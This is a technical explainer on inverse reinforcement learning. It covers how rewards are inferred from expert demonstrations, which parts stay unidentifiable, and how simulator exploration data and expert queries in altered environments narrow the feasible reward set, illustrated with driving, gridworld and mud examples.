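# Simulated exploration data in inverse reinforcement learning

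## Inferring rewards from demonstrations, and what a simulator adds

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. A program receives recordings of an expert, such as a driver, performing a task. It then looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, under which the expert's behaviour would be sensible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the IRL problem in its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had two uses in mind, teaching machines skills by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

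People can do many things without knowing how to score them. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down the right weights for these factors. Arora and Doshi (2021) give a narrower example, in which a program could use recorded trajectories of cars on freeway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver balances safety against speed in a difficult merge.

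The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. Copying works less well when circumstances change. Traffic is different on every drive, for example, and the learner's machine may not move like the one the expert used. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives the common example of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a robot that will work in the real world, under tighter constraints. A reward function can still be useful after such a change, because the robot can use it to plan for its new surroundings.

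Recordings of an expert come almost entirely from situations the expert chose to be in. A simulator can easily generate data from other situations, but it can't provide the expert's judgment of them. Most methods that combine simulators with IRL try to work around this missing judgment.

### A drive as a decision process

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of

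- states, such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane;
- actions, such as steering into the right lane;
- dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probabilities with which each action $a$ in each state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a reward function $R$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

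"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In IRL, everything on the list except $R$ may be available.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from following it, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, the sequence of states and actions produced by running the expert's policy in the environment.

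One more quantity matters throughout. The occupancy of a state is how often a policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted probability of being in a state at time $t$, and adding this up over time gives

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s).$$

When the reward depends only on the state, the value of a policy is $\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)R(s)$. The reward in a state that the expert never visits could therefore be anything without changing the value of the expert's policy.

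Ng and Russell asked which rewards make a given policy optimal. For finitely many states, label the expert's action in every state $a_1$, and write $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Let the vector $v = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ list how much each state is worth to an expert who carries on as before. Their theorem, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, restates, is that the expert is optimal exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies, in every state,

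$$P_a v \le P_{a_1} v.$$

This means that there isn't any state in which switching to another action would lead, on average, to more valuable next states. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, as do many other rewards, and Ng and Russell called this degeneracy the key issue.

The condition includes the matrix $P_a$, which describes what would have happened if the expert had taken a different action $a$. Demonstrations from an expert who always takes $a_1$ contain none of these transitions, so even writing down the constraints requires another source for them.

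### Matching features, and experts who slip

A separate reward for every state is hopeless for anything as large as driving, so most work describes states by features. A feature vector $\phi(s)$ lists a state's relevant properties, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator there were fifteen features. Five recorded the car's lateral position (three lanes, plus off the road to the left or right) and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in its lane. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the features along the way. Suppose a learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature sums lie close to the expert's, $\mu_E$. For any weights whose absolute values add up to at most one,

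$$\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \epsilon.$$

The learner does about as well as the expert on the true reward without ever learning what it is.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, measures that policy's feature sums, adds it to the pool and repeats until the margin falls below $\epsilon$. The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, a few expert trajectories brought the learner near the expert's performance, far fewer than direct copying needed. But Abbeel and Ng point out that they did not use the demonstrations to learn the transition probabilities.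 The saving in expert time depends on the dynamics being available without demonstrations.

Many policies can have the same feature sums, so feature matching alone does not determine which one to choose. It is also poorly suited to demonstrations by real people, who make mistakes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved the ambiguity by choosing the distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and otherwise assumes as little as possible. In this distribution, a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. They tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, in a road network of more than 300,000 segments. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route.

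That path formula fits environments without chance. Where outcomes are random, it makes the modelled expert too fond of gambles, as though a lucky outcome were something one could choose. The causal version that Gleave and Toyer set out avoids this by working one decision at a time:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and $V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$ is a softened maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions. A soft-optimal expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), so an action's probability grows exponentially with $Q(s,a)$. An action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as probable, so the expert sometimes makes mistakes, but rarely ones that lose a lot of reward.

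To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the expert's feature sums with those of the current soft-optimal policy and adjusts $w$ by the difference. It computes the expert's sums from the recordings and gets the policy's by planning or acting in the environment. Repeating this process can take a lot of computation or interaction. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that the number of interactions traditional IRL methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case.

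### Where the demonstrations stop

The expert's support is the set of state-action pairs that its policy visits with positive probability. For a competent expert, this is often a small part of all state-action pairs. For example, in Abbeel and Ng's experiment, one of them drove the simulated car for two minutes in a style they called "nice", avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane. Sampling ten times a second gave 1,200 data points. The car spent about 60% of the (discounted) time in the right lane and 7% off the road on the right, dodging slower traffic. It never hit anything or left the road on the left.

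So the recording doesn't show what happens when the car leaves the road on the left, such as whether it skids, how long it takes to get back, or what it might hit. More hours with the same careful driver would barely help, because the better the driver is, the fewer accidents there are to learn from.

Swamy and colleagues note that a single early mistake can put a learner in a part of the state space that the expert never entered. They illustrate this with a grid of three rows, where the goal is to stay in the top two and the expert always keeps to the middle. A learner that tends to slip downwards on its second move should go up on its first, so that the slip doesn't take it out of the top two rows. It can discover this by acting in the environment, but not by copying the expert, who never went up.

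However, going up is wise only if the top row is as good as the middle one, which the expert's behaviour doesn't establish. The example works when the candidate rewards already treat the two rows alike. If they included one that rewarded only the middle row, the learner would have reason to stay there, and exploring the grid would not show which reward was right.

### Kinds of simulator

A simulator's contribution depends on the access it allows. The most permissive kind is a generative model, which accepts any state and action and returns a sample of the next state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a global simulator. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that it in effect removes the need to explore, since the learner can query a state without first reaching it. Jamieson, in 2026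 lecture notes from the University of Washington, gives the number of queries needed for a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal over $H$ steps as $|S||A|H^3/\epsilon^2$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. A 128 by 128 grid with four actions has 65,536 state-action pairs, which is manageable, but a car that sees through a camera has too many to be manageable.

Besides the problem of size, querying a state requires specifying it, and Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* that this is often impossible. For example, it may be unclear which combinations of positions and velocities a robot arm can physically have, or which images are real frames of a video game.

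With most simulators, a program has to play from a start state, as in a game. To learn about the verge it has to drive there, which may take a great many attempts if the verge is hard to reach. A useful compromise, which Yin and colleagues call local access, is to save the simulator's state and return to it later. On Deep Sea, a benchmark built to be hard to explore, many of their learning agents solved the task easily with such resets and scored zero without them. In IRL, the expert's recordings can provide good places to restart from. Swamy and colleagues reset the learner to states that the expert had visited, which reduced the worst-case complexity of each iteration from exponential to polynomial in the length of the task. But a learner that always starts from the expert's states gets less practice at recovering from its own errors, so their practical method mixes these resets with ordinary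 starts.

Sometimes the designer has only logged data and no simulator, so they fit a model of the dynamics to the data and treat the model as the world. Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage that such a model can be reused to plan for new tasks without collecting more data. But the designer can't query transitions missing from the log, and Jamieson warns that the fitted model may be catastrophically wrong away from the data. This problem is especially serious in IRL. If the log contains only the expert's demonstrations, the model is accurate only in the situations they cover, and its predictions for a car on the verge are guesswork. A log of varied, clumsy driving would be more useful here than another log of good driving.

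### Transitions, practice and altered environments

A simulator most directly provides transitions. Here, exploration data are transitions that a policy other than the expert's collects in a simulator, with no expert reward attached. We can use them to estimate the transition probabilities $P_a$ in Ng and Russell's condition and the learner's feature expectations in feature matching.

Simulated exploration data contains no expert judgement. A program can run a simulated car off the left side of the road ten thousand times and learn precisely how the car slides, but those runs won't show how much the driver minds leaving the road.

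Simulated runs can, however, change what we can infer from the expert's existing choices. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow truck for ten seconds beside a grass verge. If simulated runs show that driving on the verge would have got the car safely past in four seconds, and we assume the driver is optimal and ignore discounting, then the penalty for a second on the grass must be at least two and a half times the penalty for a second of waiting. This is only a lower bound. If the runs show instead that the verge drops into a ditch, the driver may have stayed behind the truck to avoid the ditch and might not mind grass at all.

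Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five driving styles, some of them deliberately bad, and the car never went off the road on the left. Yet the published weights on that feature ranged from −0.0001 to −0.1098. The styles differed in other ways, and Abbeel and Ng say that their theory gives no guarantees about individual weights. But such a wide range for a place the car never entered is a reason to be cautious about treating the weights as the driver's preferences, since they come from comparing the demonstrations with whatever policies the algorithm happened to try.

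Neural-network versions of IRL make the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes an early version in which a network learns to assign lower cost to expert trajectories than to others. A policy then learns to minimise that cost, and the next round of fitting includes its new trajectories. The method assumes that non-expert trajectories should have a higher cost, although no expert has evaluated them.

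A simulator can also supply practice on tasks whose rewards the designer does know, such as reaching a given exit or holding a given speed. This helps with finding the features, which the formulas above take as given. Abbeel and Ng picked their fifteen features by hand and listed automatic feature construction among the open problems. An agent that has practised many tasks on the same roads may have learned which properties of a situation tend to matter, often in the form of successor features, the expected discounted sum of future features under a given policy. Because the rewards in this data are the designer's, using the learned features to infer the expert's reward assumes that it depends on the same features. This is usually reasonable when the practice tasks resemble the expert's.

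Finally, a simulator can alter the environment and put the expert back in it. For example, it can close a lane, ice the road or widen the verge, then record how the driver responds. These new data do contain judgement, because the expert is making the choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward stays the same. This approach also requires the expert to provide more demonstrations.

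## Working out what the demonstrations leave undetermined

Ng and Russell's condition lets us check whether a given reward makes the expert optimal. A formula that generates every such reward is more useful because it separates what we can learn from the demonstrations, what we can learn from a simulator, and what the designer has to assume. We assume for now that we know the expert's policy exactly, so more of the same demonstrations can't resolve whatever is still unknown.

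### Every reward that fits

Write $V(s)$ for the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. The best action in $s$ earns its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, so

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big].$$

An optimal expert takes only actions that attain this maximum. Any other action may fall short of it by some amount $A(s,a) \ge 0$. Solving for the reward gives

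$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_E(a \mid s) = 0],$$

where the last factor is 1 for actions the expert never takes in $s$ and 0 for the others.

The argument also works in reverse. We can pick any number $V(s)$ for each state and any non-negative penalty $A(s,a)$ for each action the expert avoids, and compute $r$ from the formula. Then $V$ satisfies the equation for the optimal value, and the expert's actions attain the maximum, so the expert is optimal. The rewards generated this way make up the feasible reward set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves the corresponding result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and credits the version for endless tasks to Metelli and colleagues.

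The set is very large. The grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 65,536 unknown rewards. If the expert always takes the same action in a given cell, the formula has 16,384 free values of $V$ and 49,152 free penalties, also 65,536 in total. So even perfect knowledge of an optimal expert's policy doesn't determine any of these rewards. It only rules out combinations of rewards for which some penalty would be negative.

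That count assumes we know what the expert would do in every cell. Where the expert never goes, we don't know which action should go unpenalized, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the reward there is almost unconstrained. The exception is that if we make an unvisited region very attractive, we have to penalize the step into it enough that the expert would still stay out.

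With transition probabilities $P$ estimated from exploration data, a program can test a candidate reward by computing $V$ through planning and checking whether any penalty is negative. But $V$ and $A$ remain undetermined however long the simulator runs. Lindner and colleagues find the same division when both the expert's policy and the dynamics must be estimated from samples. Their bound on the error in the reward has one term for each, and running the simulator without the expert reduces only the dynamics term.

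### Potential shaping

The $V$ terms in the formula are a case of potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and pay the agent an extra $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory, nearly all these payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. Setting $\Phi = -V$ and averaging over next states gives the $V$ terms above.

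Shaping can make a reward look very odd without affecting how anyone should drive. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere. The car now earns 9 for pulling into the right lane, loses 1 for each step it stays there and loses 10 for leaving. A car that pulls in and stays forever earns 9 and then loses a discounted total of 9, so it gains nothing overall from the shaping. Someone who looked only at the individual rewards might wrongly conclude that the driver enjoys changing lanes and dislikes the right lane.

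Gleave and Toyer say that differences of scale and shaping can be ignored for this reason, which is right when the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A reward of the form $r(s,a)$ can't depend on that state, so the formula for the feasible set uses the term's average over next states, computed with the dynamics of the source environment, where the expert was observed. If we use that reward in an environment with different dynamics, the shaping terms no longer cancel and can change which policy is best. A different discount factor can have the same effect.

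### An expert who avoids the mud

For example, suppose an agent in state S can take the action "left" to G (good ground) or "right" to M (mud), and then stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9. We know that $r(S) = 0$ and $r(G) = 1$, but we don't know $m$, the reward in M.

Staying in G forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so going left is worth 9 and going right is worth $9m$. An optimal expert who always goes left shows only that $m \le 1$. In the formula, the penalty on "right" is $9 - 9m$, which only has to be non-negative. Exploration would show that "right" leads to M and that M has no exit, but this wouldn't narrow the range of $m$.

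Suppose the learner has to act in a second environment. A short path reaches G with probability 0.8 but ends in M with probability 0.2, so it is worth $7.2 + 1.8m$. A detour always reaches G, one step later, and is worth 8.1. The short path is better only if $m$ is above 0.5, and the demonstrations are consistent with values on either side. Exploration supplies the slip probability and the length of the detour, which determine the threshold, so the designer at least knows to find out whether $m$ is above or below 0.5 for the expert.

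A soft-optimal expert reveals more, because it sometimes goes right. The weight on its entropy bonus is called the temperature. At temperature 1, the log-odds of "left" (the logarithm of how many times likelier it is than "right") equal the difference in value between the two actions, $9(1-m)$. With enough demonstrations we could count the rights and solve for $m$. The number needed depends heavily on how bad M is:

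| Reward in M | Log-odds of "left" | How often the expert goes right | Demonstrations needed for a standard error of 0.1 in $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 91 | about 110 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 in 8,104 | about 10,000 |
| −1 | 18 | 1 in 66 million | about 81 million |

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes the general pattern in terms of curvature. The more sharply the soft-optimal expert's value curves as we change the reward slightly in some direction, the more the expert's behaviour responds and the fewer demonstrations we need to estimate that part of the reward. Where the curvature is exactly zero, as it is for potential shaping and for rewards in unreachable states, no number of demonstrations is enough. In the example the curvature is $81p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going right. For $m = -1$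 this is about one millionth, so a reward can be identifiable in principle but impossible to estimate from any real dataset.

A bound on $m$ is sometimes enough. A thousand demonstrations without a single "right" would put $m$ below about 0.36 with 95% confidence, which is enough to choose the detour. But if the short path slips into M only one time in twenty, it is worth $8.55 + 0.45m$, and the detour is better only if $m$ is below −1. Telling $m = -0.5$ from $m = -1.5$ would take about two million demonstrations. Accidents often involve a small chance of something very bad, and we can learn little about how bad it is from a competent expert's choices.

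I would also be wary of such estimates even with millions of demonstrations, because they depend on whether the expert's rarest mistakes follow the assumed formula.

If a real driver goes right once in 10,000 trips just because of distraction, the fitted $m$ will be near 0, even if the driver regards M as a catastrophe.

### What a soft-optimal expert settles

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what a soft-optimal policy reveals. They assume that we know the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature $\lambda$, and that the policy gives every action a positive probability. The rewards that fit are then

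$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

with exactly one reward for each choice of the function $v$. This resembles the formula for an optimal expert, except that a measurable quantity, $\lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)$, has replaced the unknown penalty. On the grid, the policy now settles 49,152 of the 65,536 numbers and leaves 16,384 free, one for each cell.

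In the mud example we could solve for $m$ only because we had assumed that the actions themselves carried no penalty. Without that assumption, log-odds of 9 could mean that M is worth 0 per step and going right has no penalty, or that M is as good as G, with $m = 1$, and choosing "right" has a penalty of 9. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, since they differ only by shaping, with $v(M)$ raised by 10. They predict different behaviour in the second environment, where neither path involves choosing "right". The detour is better if M is worth 0, by 8.1 to 7.2, but the short path is better if M is as good as G, by 9 to 8.1. According to Cao and colleagues, the fundamental difficulty of IRL is that an action's probability reflects its immediate and future rewards together, and the policy alone doesn't separate them.

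They also point out that a soft-optimal expert would eventually reveal the dynamics. If it can get from any state to any other, it tries every action infinitely often, and we can estimate $P$ by counting. Exploration data are therefore unnecessary in theory, but in practice an expert with $m = -1$ would need an average of 66 million trips from S to show where "right" leads, while a simulator can show it in one.

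### Watching the expert in two environments

A second environment can distinguish the two explanations for why the expert avoids the mud by swapping the actions, so that "right" leads to G and "left" to M. An expert who dislikes M will now usually choose "right", while one who dislikes choosing "right" will still usually choose "left".

Cao and colleagues' theorem specifies how different two environments with the same states and actions must be to determine the reward. Each environment gives a formula for the reward that contains its own unknown function $v$. Equating the two formulas gives one linear equation for each state-action pair. The environments differ enough, or are "value-distinguishing", if these equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

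Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Write $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ for the matrices of transition probabilities under action $a$ in the two environments, and $k$ for the number of actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

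The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value. The condition requires a rank one less than this, because the constant remains undetermined. In the mud example with swapped actions, the rank is 4, but the condition requires 5. The two environments determine the reward of state M relative to state G, but not the reward of state S, because no trajectory returns to S.

Larger environments often pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 draws had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 cells, changing the probability of a random push from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough. Changing only the discount factor also worked. In general, changing the discount factor is enough when only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action.

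A driver's choices can't show whether it likes or dislikes rain, because nothing it does can affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, and they prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts can identify the reward.

The theorems also assume that the policies and dynamics are known. Tiny errors in estimated dynamics can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test with a safety margin that grows with the error. More exploration data reduce the margin needed, but we would still have to use demonstrations to estimate the probability of an action the expert takes once in 66 million trips. For fully optimal experts, Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Amin and Singh in which suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale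 factor. The scale remains unknown because these experts make no mistakes from which to infer it.

### Transferring a reward without identifying it

We usually want a reward so that we can act well in a particular environment, and this can require much less than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives an optimal policy in a new environment exactly when observing another expert there would not rule out any more rewards. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

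They tested it on a windy grid, where the wind's direction was an exogenous part of the state. Adding experts who acted under different winds narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, and adding more didn't narrow it further. The true reward was still not identified, but the inferred reward produced the right policy under a new distribution of winds. They found something similar in an economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest, where productivity is exogenous. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification, yet the reward inferred from two environments transferred to a third with much larger productivity shocks.

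In the same model, the reward could be identified exactly if it was assumed to be a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment). This is a strong argument for using features, whose weights also apply in states the expert seldom visits. But the argument holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, and the rank calculation doesn't test whether it is.

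These results also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues let it depend on the next state as well, and find that transfer can then fail badly. In a single environment, behaviour reveals at most the average reward over next states, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another can leave behaviour unchanged. They prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, we can choose a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly but has any average value we like in the new environment. For example, if slipping from S into M on the short path never happened in the source environment, a reward that fits could assign the slip minus a million or plus a million.

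One way to avoid this is to make the state include everything that matters, so that being in the mud has its own reward regardless of how the agent got there. This is often reasonable, but it is an assumption about the expert.

### Choosing one reward to act on

A robot needs a reward to act on, even if the set is large. Many algorithms return whichever member of the set they find. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calls these "best-case" methods, because they work in a new environment if that reward happens to be the right one. In the mud example, such a method could return $m = 1$ and send the robot down the short path.

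For some purposes, any reward that fits the demonstrations will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that setting $v = 0$ in Cao and colleagues' formula leaves $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s)$ at temperature 1, so a program that learns to copy a soft-optimal expert has already found a reward that fits. With the same dynamics and discount factor, this reward also gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The choice of reward matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change.

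The same work proposes choosing by normalisation. The designer specifies a reference policy $\mu$ and fixes its average immediate reward in each state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s).$$

The simplest version fixes the reward of one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, at zero. To find the reward that satisfies the constraint, we first solve

$$Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a'),$$

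and then set $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a') + g(s)$. The solution is unique, and both steps can use standard regression methods.

The normalisation makes the reward unique, but not necessarily correct. There is nothing to choose in G and M, so the normalisation alone sets their rewards. If $g$ is zero everywhere, M comes out as good as G, and the formula attributes all of the expert's reluctance to the act of going right. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a transferred reward is defined only once a normalisation is fixed. The method is more convincing when $g$ comes from evidence. In medicine, for instance, hospital records of patients' outcomes under standard care could supply the average reward in each state, which neither the doctors' choices nor a simulator of the transitions contains.

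Another option is to plan with the average of the plausible rewards. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this minimises the average loss across them. If we think $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the average is 0 and we should take the detour. The hard part is choosing the distribution to average over. The work on reward centroids shows that drawing every reward uniformly between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. It bounds the values and penalties instead of the rewards, which makes every deterministic policy equally likely for an optimal expert in the source environment, though not necessarily in other environments.

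For an optimal expert, the resulting average, or centroid, is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. The algorithm assigns $1/|A|$ to every action in an unvisited state, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. For a soft-optimal expert who can reach every state, the centroid is again $\log\pi(a \mid s)$, up to scale and a constant.

These rewards encourage the learner to repeat the expert's actions, even when the actions have new consequences. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, when the new environment reversed all the arrow keys, the learner still tended to press the keys the expert had pressed. This makes sense if the expert cared about the keys, but a driver usually cares where the car goes. The score for unvisited states is also arbitrary, because it depends on the number of available actions, which is unrelated to how much the expert dislikes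 mud. If we used this score as $m$, the short path and the detour would tie with two available actions ($m = 0.5$), but the detour would be better with four ($m = 0.25$).

A more cautious designer can minimise the worst-case loss. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the robust choice as the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest, with distance measured by the loss in the intended use. This centre can lie outside the set, as the centre of a ring does, so the safest reward to act on may be one that the expert's behaviour has already ruled out.

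In the mud example, suppose $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Taking the detour loses at most 0.9 compared with the better path, when $m = 1$, while taking the short path can lose 2.7, when $m = -1$. A robot that must choose one path should therefore take the detour. If $m$ could be as low as −10, the short path could lose 18.9. Without some lower limit on $m$, the possible loss is infinite. Demonstrations from an expert who always goes left don't provide that limit.

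## Exploring the simulator and asking the expert there

One way to learn more about the mud is to put the expert in it and ask what to do next. This doesn't help in the original example, because M has no exit and the expert has no choice to make. Suppose instead that an agent in M can either stay or move permanently to bare ground, where the reward is 0. If an optimal expert leaves, then $m \le 0$, which is enough to choose the detour in the second environment. A soft-optimal expert with $m = -1$ and temperature 1 would leave about 61% of the time, and about 220 answers would give an estimate of $m$ with a standard error of 0.1. Reaching the same precision from full trips starting in S would take almost half a million trips, because the expert so rarely enters the mud.

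With a simulator, the designer can ask the expert such questions without putting anyone in danger. But there are usually far too many states to ask about every one, so the designer has to decide where to explore and where to ask.

### Sampling every state and action

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) starts with the most convenient case, in which the learner can query a generative model with any state-action pair. Each query returns a sampled next state and the action the expert would take in the queried state. The simplest strategy is to query every state-action pair equally often until the estimates are precise enough.

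How precise is the resulting reward? Lindner and colleagues adapt the analysis to tasks with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and $R$. Write hats for estimates. For every reward $r$ that fits the true expert and dynamics, there is a reward $\hat r$ that fits the estimated ones and satisfies

$$|r_h(s,a) - \hat r_h(s,a)| \le A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi^E_h(a \mid s) - \hat\pi^E_h(a \mid s)\big| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

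The subscript $h$ is the time step, and $A$ and $V$ are the penalties and values from the formula for the feasible reward set. Neither can exceed $(H-h)R$, the most reward that can still be collected. The first term comes from mistakes about what the expert would do, and the second comes from mistakes about the dynamics.

These two errors shrink at very different speeds. If the expert always gives the same answer in a given state, one answer removes the first error in that state, but estimating a slip probability of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,600 simulated attempts. This is convenient because simulated attempts are usually much easier to get than a person's answers.

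For uniform sampling, Lindner and colleagues bound the number of queries by

$$n \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^5 R^2 S A}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are now the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss in total reward, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors, including one for the permitted probability of failure $\delta$. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of the task multiplies it by 32. One factor of $H$ disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the time step.

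The guarantee is that each reward in the feasible set has a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to nearly as good a policy, and vice versa. It doesn't identify which reward is the expert's. Metelli and colleagues tried four rules for picking one reward from the estimated set on 200 randomly generated decision processes. Picking at random improved with more data, but had more trouble getting close to zero error than the three rules with a rationale, such as choosing the reward that makes the expert's actions best by the widest margin.

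Their algorithm, TRAVEL, also improves on uniform sampling when the designer knows the target environment. It concentrates queries on the state-action pairs that a plausibly optimal policy would visit in the target. In a chain of six states with ten actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with fewer than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although it did slightly worse at the very start. But it relies on the strong assumption that every reward that fits the source also makes the true optimal policy optimal in the target. The mud example violates this assumption because $m = 1$ and $m = -1$ both fit the source but make different paths optimal in the target.

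Could a cleverer strategy avoid most of these queries? Not if we want the whole feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of queries of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the largest permitted error in any single reward. Uniform sampling matches this up to logarithmic factors. The extra $S$ is the price of being accurate for every reward in the set at once.

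This lower bound holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it comes entirely from having to learn the dynamics. For example, every action in a state may lead to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, except for one that leads to the good outcome slightly more often and that the expert never takes. A reward consistent with the expert's policy has to penalise that action, or the expert would have chosen it. The learner must therefore try every action the expert rejects often enough to find this one.

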